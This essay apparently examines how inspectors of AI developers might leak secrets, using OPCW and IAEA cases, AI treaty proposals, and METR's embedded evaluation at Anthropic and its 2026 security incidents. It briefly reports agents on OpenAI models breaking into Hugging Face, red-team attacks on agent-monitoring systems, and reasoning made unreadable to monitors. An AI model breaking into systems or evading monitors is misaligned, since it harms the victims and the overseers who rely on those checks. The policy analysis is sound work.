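Discipline is the only one of these remedies that either inspectorate is known to have used, when the OPCW censured the two Douma inspectors. There is no publicly known case of immunity being waived over a breach of confidentiality, of a company being compensated, or of a claim or sanctions under the 1998 Act. Iran threatened legal action over the leaked Natanz report but is not known to have asked for arbitration. Greco wrote in 1991 that allegations of misconduct against IAEA staff had been few and not very significant.

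No inspector is publicly known to have leaked a trade secret, so it is unsurprising that companies have not used these remedies. The American law is therefore untested. Nobody knows how much evidence a court would require before the government had to disprove a claim, or how it would value a trade secret such as the catalyst and temperature used in a chemical process.

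## What the record implies for AI firms asked to admit inspectors

No international body inspects AI developers yet, so there are no leaks from such inspections to study. But most of what an inspector would see at an AI company resembles something that has already leaked from the OPCW or the IAEA, or that someone has tried to steal from them. A developer can use those cases to judge which of its secrets an inspectorate would be most likely to lose, and how.

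### What an inspector could learn

An international agreement to limit AI would probably cap the computing power that companies use to train their models. Inspectors would then want to know how many specialised chips a company has, where they are, and how long it used them for each training run. They might also ask for the results of tests for dangerous abilities, records of unauthorised actions by the company's models, and a description of its training methods. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission request source code when it evaluates a model itself. Some proposals would also have inspectors monitor the places where developers store model weights.

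| Information | Likeliest way out | Closest known case |
|---|---|---|
| Size and timing of training runs | State leak | The leaked report of December 2020 on new centrifuges at Natanz |
| Number and location of chips | State leak | The leaked report of February 2026 on uranium in the Isfahan tunnels |
| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | State leak | The OPCW papers on the Salisbury poisoning |
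| Safety incidents | Staff leak | The Douma drafts and emails on WikiLeaks |
| Training methods | Staff leak, from memory | No real case; the engineer in the trial inspection at Luling comes closest |
| Source code | Staff leak, by copying files | Henderson's USB drive |
| Weaknesses in the company's security | Theft | The inspectors' papers that Iran obtained |
| Model weights | Theft | The Russian attempt on the OPCW's wireless network, which failed |

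Figures on chips and training runs would probably leak first. Member states would need them to judge whether a country was keeping the agreement, and reports that go to many governments reach the press quickly. The damage to the developer would usually be modest. A rival might learn that a large training run ended in March and guess when the new model would come out. Leaking the location of the chips would be more dangerous, because a data centre could become a military target. If somebody bombed one, its owner's government would probably suspect the inspectors, as Iran does, even if the building had been visible in satellite images for years.

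Test results can themselves be harmful. Testers find out whether a model can help someone make a poison by asking it to, so their records may contain working instructions. The Salisbury papers posed the same problem because they included a nerve agent formula.

The Douma papers leaked after a quarrel over how managers had worded a report, and a report on an AI incident could easily start a similar quarrel. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for AI developers, puts internal incidents in its most sensitive category of data, along with release dates, training processes and model architectures (internal designs) (METR, 2026).

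Training methods are the hardest to protect because an inspector can remember them after leaving. The people best able to judge a training method are also the people a rival would most like to hire. Source code is too long to remember, so anyone who wanted it would have to copy files, which an inspectorate can do more to prevent.

Inspectors' notes may also contain things the company itself did not know. In 2026 METR published two reports on exercises in which staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside a company. One took place at Anthropic and the other at OpenAI, where someone from the nonprofit Redwood Research took part. The testers found new vulnerabilities both times. Until the company has fixed them, notes on such weaknesses would be as useful to a thief as the IAEA's planned questions were to Iran.

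Weights are the only item in the table that gives a thief the whole product, usable without knowing how the developer trained the model. But nobody can memorise them, and their size makes them slow to copy over a restricted network. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers), stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the computers that hold it to 10 megabits a second, copying it takes more than nine days (8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁷ bits per second = 800,000 seconds). A portable drive would be much quicker, so the developer must also control who can plug one in. A traffic limit would not protect a training method, which might fit on one page.

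### How proposed AI agreements would protect secrets

Several 2025 proposals for verifying AI agreements take the OPCW or the IAEA as a model, but some pay more attention to confidentiality than others.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) draws on the OPCW in proposing on-site audits of large data centres, chips that report on their own use, and cloud providers' usage logs that identify customers. It would also let states demand surprise inspections of suspect sites, like the OPCW's "challenge inspections". Its list of what makes the OPCW's system work includes inspections, sampling and the checking of accounts, but not the confidentiality rules. The record is less helpful for challenge inspections than for routine ones, because no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection. Logs that name a cloud provider's customers would extend the risk of leaks to companies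 that never agreed to an inspection.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would have the United States and China each run their own verification effort. The commentary cites as precedents for protecting information the IAEA's confidentiality clause, which requires the agency to take "every precaution" with commercial secrets, and the "third party rule" between intelligence services, under which a service may not pass on what it receives without the supplier's consent. The commentary also says that IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks.

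These precedents are weaker than they look. Iran accuses the IAEA of breaking the clause on precautions. Neither inspectorate is publicly known to have waived an employee's immunity over a leak, so the threat of prison is so far theoretical. The third party rule works between services that can punish each other by withholding information. A company cannot punish an inspectorate that way, and under this draft the company's information could also end up with two governments whose security the inspectorate cannot check.

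*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the biological weapons treaty because it feared for its trade secrets. The paper therefore proposes inspecting only the largest groups of chips and designing the inspections to protect trade secrets. It treats an international agency as a long-term goal and notes that the IAEA's model inspection agreement came thirteen years after the agency's founding. Limiting inspections to large sites would spare most companies, but those still inspected would be the ones with the most valuable secrets.

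Other proposals would reduce what inspectors see. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres apart from ordinary data centres and military sites, so that inspectors don't come across unrelated secrets. The separation would serve the same purpose as covering equipment at a chemical plant before a visit. To check every use of a particular model, the paper suggests keeping its weights at a few monitored locations that are secure even against insiders, such as a developer trying to evade the rules.

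A developer would want the locations that hold its model weights to be secure against the inspectors as well. Fewer copies are easier to guard, but a state that wanted the weights would then know where to look.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws on the IAEA's method of checking that a state's declarations are both correct and complete. It also considers zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets a company prove it did a calculation correctly without showing the data. Earlier methods for applying these proofs to AI revealed the model's architecture, which developers often treat as highly sensitive. A developer using those methods could keep its weights secret but still reveal part of the model's design.

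### What developers already accept from outsiders

AI developers already admit outsiders on terms they have negotiated themselves. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company. Anthropic committed to the idea, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said it would do the same. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

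According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the negotiations said that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published, because they feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

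These measures resemble those for chemical inspections, where officials escort the inspectors throughout. The ban on working for two companies at once would not stop an evaluator from later moving to a rival, the danger that worried the US Office of Technology Assessment in 1993.

The talks over confidentiality leaked too. Reuters' sources spoke anonymously because the matter was private, and Reuters had seen a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Either side could have supplied the contract. The leak revealed no technical secrets, but it suggests that disputes over what the public may know are likely to leak.

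On 15 October Anthropic announced terms closer to Amodei's promise. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance.

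Anthropic said in a post quoted by Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look slightly more independent than it is, since banks don't choose their examiners.

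METR is the only evaluator on the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators on the middle tier receive less information but may publish on similar terms. Those on the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it wants to learn to work with new evaluators before it gives them more freedom. This is a sensible way to limit leaks, but a reviewer must keep the company's goodwill to gain better access.

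OpenAI normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. An August 2026 report by METR and Redwood Research tested that arrangement. It covered a July incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Reuters reported that the visit to OpenAI grew from a planned two days to six, and that the most complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last of three trips. The two nonprofits changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's comments but said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They also said they had considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents.

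The treaty gives the OPCW's inspectors a right to enter factories, so they don't depend on being invited back. Evaluators who do depend on invitations have to bargain over access and the wording of their reports, which may protect secrets well but makes the reports less reliable.

Information that a company regards as secret may also bear on whether its model is dangerous. If a developer changed its architecture so that the model did more of its reasoning in a form people cannot read, the model would be harder to monitor, and a competitor would like to know about the change. METR can read Anthropic's risk assessments but not the architecture, so it might have to infer such a change from the model's behaviour.

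An outside reviewer can sometimes see more than it can publish. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covered Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The reviewers read five passages missing from the report's public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to mark where private evidence had influenced their conclusions. Readers cannot check that evidence, but they know where they have to take METR's word.

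### METR's near-misses

There is no publicly known case of an outside evaluator leaking a developer's secrets. METR has come close enough to give a useful warning.

METR's confidentiality rules are in some ways stricter than the OPCW's. METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality in February, from public to internally siloed. Only researchers working on an evaluation can see what an unreleased model writes, and they refer to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda" even when everyone in the room knows which one it is. New staff practise answering awkward questions. METR warns that even saying "we don't have access to that model" reveals information, because a listener can work out the rest by elimination. It logs slips and near-misses and reviews them afterwards.

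The rules did not prevent two security incidents in 2026. In March a researcher put an AI agent on a server outside METR's systems. A flaw in the researcher's app switched off its login check without warning, and an attacker got the agent's API key, the password that gives a program access to an AI model, by asking the agent for it. Over the next three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 in credits on public models. METR did not notice because it was used to running huge tests, had received the credits free, and had set no spending limit on the key.

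In early May, hackers began probing METR's systems and sending its staff deceptive emails. They appeared to want money, and possibly access to the newest models. Around the same time, METR accidentally left its database of test results open to queries through a public website. The database was supposed to contain only results from public models, but some sensitive results had got in by mistake. An independent researcher found the flaw and reported it. The hackers had tried the same page in passing, but METR believes they didn't find the flaw or read any private data.

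METR called both incidents near-misses. Its security consultants confirmed its findings on the first, but the conclusion about the second rests mainly on METR's own account, which it showed to several AI companies before publication. The incidents resemble the 2012 IAEA breach, in which hackers took the agency's list of experts from an old server. In both organisations, the most closely guarded system was not breached, and the weakness was somewhere staff no longer thought of as sensitive.

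### Auditors and regulators

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 asks for less than Anthropic's arrangement with METR. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each of the six companies is to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who reports to a committee of the company's board.

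The accord sets no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and Reuters reports that it does not specify how the reviews should be conducted. The confidentiality terms therefore depend on each company's contract with the auditor it chooses. Few people need to see the results, so the risk of a leak is small, but other governments could hardly rely on a check whose findings go to the company's own board. No leak from an audit under the accord is publicly known, but the accord is too recent for this to mean much.

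The European Commission has legal powers to investigate AI firms, so it does not need an invitation. Its AI Office, which enforces the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, sent its first requests for information in August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is probably right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August. Some of them concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Others asked more than thirty companies about copyright and the content used for training.

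The answers about security could be especially sensitive, because the Commission asked how companies guard their models against theft and insiders. Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, including source code, to ask only for data it strictly needs, and to secure what it receives. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed the requests publicly but did not name the companies. No leak of their answers is publicly known.

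Regulators have been vaguer about protecting models than about protecting documents. In May, journalists asked how the Commission would keep its access secure if it took up OpenAI's offer to show it a powerful cybersecurity model. A spokesman promised the necessary precautions but gave no details, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not say what that means, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out. They propose a common way of classifying access. This would also help with security, since a developer could agree on safeguards for each level instead of negotiating them for every visit.

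### Whether the chemical record carries over

The best evidence for trusting inspectors is that the OPCW has carried out at least 4,682 industry inspections without a publicly known loss of a trade secret. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that inspectors would add little to the threat of theft that chemical companies already faced, and the same would be true for AI developers. Six evaluators would add very few people to the thousands of employees whom a foreign intelligence service could already try to recruit.

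Many of the IAEA's leaks also did limited damage because they only made figures public sooner. If an AI inspectorate leaked similar figures about chips, a developer might be embarrassed but would still have its product.

However, a chemical company had much less to lose from one leak than an AI developer does. Suppose a plant's secret process is worth $30 million and a model's weights are worth $3 billion. If 0.6% of visits led to a leak, which is the upper limit assuming that one leak in ten becomes public, the average loss per visit would be $180,000 for the plant and $18 million for the developer. The developer might reasonably refuse inspections at a leak rate that would barely concern the plant's owner.

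An embedded team learns far more than inspectors on a visit of a day or so. Up to 10% of the 300 chemical inspectors could have been dishonest, if only one dishonest inspector in ten would have been caught. A team of six picked at random from such a group would have a 47% chance of including at least one dishonest inspector (1 − 0.9⁶). This is a worst case, not an estimate, and evaluators who applied to work on AI safety may be more careful than average. Still, the chemical record does not prove to a developer that a permanent team is safe.

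Thousands of uneventful visits to chemical plants give a developer some evidence about how well inspectors protect ordinary business secrets, but very little about whether an inspectorate could protect model weights from a state determined to get them. No state is known to have planned an operation in The Hague to steal a herbicide formula. Russian intelligence officers went there when the OPCW was handling the Salisbury and Douma cases, and Iran obtained the files of IAEA inspectors who were investigating Iran. The weights of a leading model would interest governments at least as much as those files did.

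Weights are also the one item that inspectors seldom need to hold. They can count chips, read incident records and run tests on a model while the weights stay on the developer's computers. OpenAI says its outside testing includes reviews by specialists of how the company measures risk, and these do not require a copy of the model either. A developer that fears its weights will leak has good reason to refuse to hand over a copy, but this does not justify refusing inspections.

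### Designs that answer particular failures

Letting fewer people read inspection reports could reduce the risk of leaks. The IAEA's reports on Iran are available to more than 1,000 users, if Iran's count is right. Suppose each reader independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a given report. With 1,000 readers, the chance of a leak is 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and with 35 it falls to 3.4%. Real readers are not equally likely to leak, and one with a political reason to do so may be among the 35. A smaller group would still help investigators by leaving them far fewer suspects.

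**Findings without the data behind them.** An AI inspectorate could tell its members that every training run it checked was below the agreed limit, and keep the exact sizes and dates to itself. The summary has to answer the question that members care about. The IAEA's "effective kilograms" would not, because they don't show how close the uranium is to weapons grade. In the dispute over Parchin, the public had to take Amano's word for a secret method. To avoid that, an AI inspectorate should publish its methods before the first inspection and keep only the measurements secret.

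If inspectors found that a company had exceeded the limit, governments would want evidence, not just a verdict, before they imposed sanctions. The agreement could let inspectors give more detail in that case to a small panel that includes representatives of rival states. A company that kept the rules would then expose less information than one that broke them.

**Separate computers.** If the OPCW had been able to keep its Highly Protected files off portable drives, Henderson could not have given them to a university. An AI company can lower that risk by letting inspectors read its files only on the company's computers, much as the IAEA lets states keep sensitive designs on their premises. METR's staff at Anthropic already use company computers. But if inspectors do all their work on those computers, the company may learn what they suspect, which would give it the same advantage that Iran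 gained from the IAEA's papers. Inspectors should therefore read the company's files on its computers but write their notes on their own.

A log of every download will not stop a leak if nobody looks at it. METR missed three weeks of theft even though it had plenty of usage data. An inspectorate could limit how much each employee can open in a day and have a second person approve anything above that. For weights, the developer could require two people, one from the developer and one from the inspectorate, to be present for any work on the computers that hold them.

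**Published breach counts.** Each year, an AI inspectorate could publish the number of breaches and near-misses, the kind of information involved, and whether and how it got out. METR's account of its two incidents is a better model than the OPCW's bare count of member states' errors. Publishing would make the inspectorate look worse than one that stayed silent, and its opponents would use the figures against it, so the agreement should make publication compulsory.

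The inspectorate could also measure how many leaks it would catch. It could place harmless false details in some files, such as an invented name for a training run, and ask a trusted outsider to try to smuggle them out. If it detected 12 of 20 attempts, its detection rate for that kind of leak would be about 60%, though real spies might be harder to catch. Nobody has such a figure for chemical inspections.

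Whelan and Henderson could not take their scientific objections to anyone independent of the Director-General. An AI inspectorate could protect dissent by setting up a panel outside the management, with its own experts cleared to see confidential files. An inspector who thought a report understated a model's abilities could ask the panel to review it, and attach a short dissent if he still disagreed. Such a panel might have tested Henderson's assumption about the height of the fall before he gave files to his professors, and so spared the OPCW a long argument.

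Parts of such a system already exist. METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened a tool for whistleblowers. The EU's secrecy rule, unlike the OPCW's rules, has an exception for disclosures that reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. In September 2026 more than 200 researchers signed a letter asking that evaluators control their findings and be protected from retaliation. The draft treaty on superintelligence considers whether countries should treat the persecution of AI whistleblowers as grounds for asylum. None of this would stop someone who leaks for money, or an inspector who loses the argument and goes to the press anyway.

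An agreement could bar inspectors from working for an AI developer for a year or two after they leave, and pay them during that time. An unpaid ban would deter the specialists the inspectorate needs most. Even a paid ban has limited value for secrets that stay useful after it ends, although AI methods go out of date faster than the recipe for a weedkiller.

**Compensation.** The OPCW's treaty exempts it from liability when its staff breach confidentiality, so a developer would have reason to ask for better terms. States could contribute to a fund that pays for proven losses even when the leaker has not been identified. European law shows that an international institution can be held liable and keep operating. In 1985 the European Court of Justice ordered the Commission to pay half the losses of Stanley Adams, who had secretly given it evidence against his employer, the drug company Hoffmann-La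 Roche. The Commission had given Hoffmann-La Roche documents that helped it identify him.

A fund could reasonably cover a leaked training method or the loss of a customer, but it could do little about stolen weights. METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, far less than it would cost to replace a leading model. Money also would not get the copy back or make the thief's use of it safe, so an inspectorate that promised to pay for lost weights would still have to make sure that its staff never had a copy.
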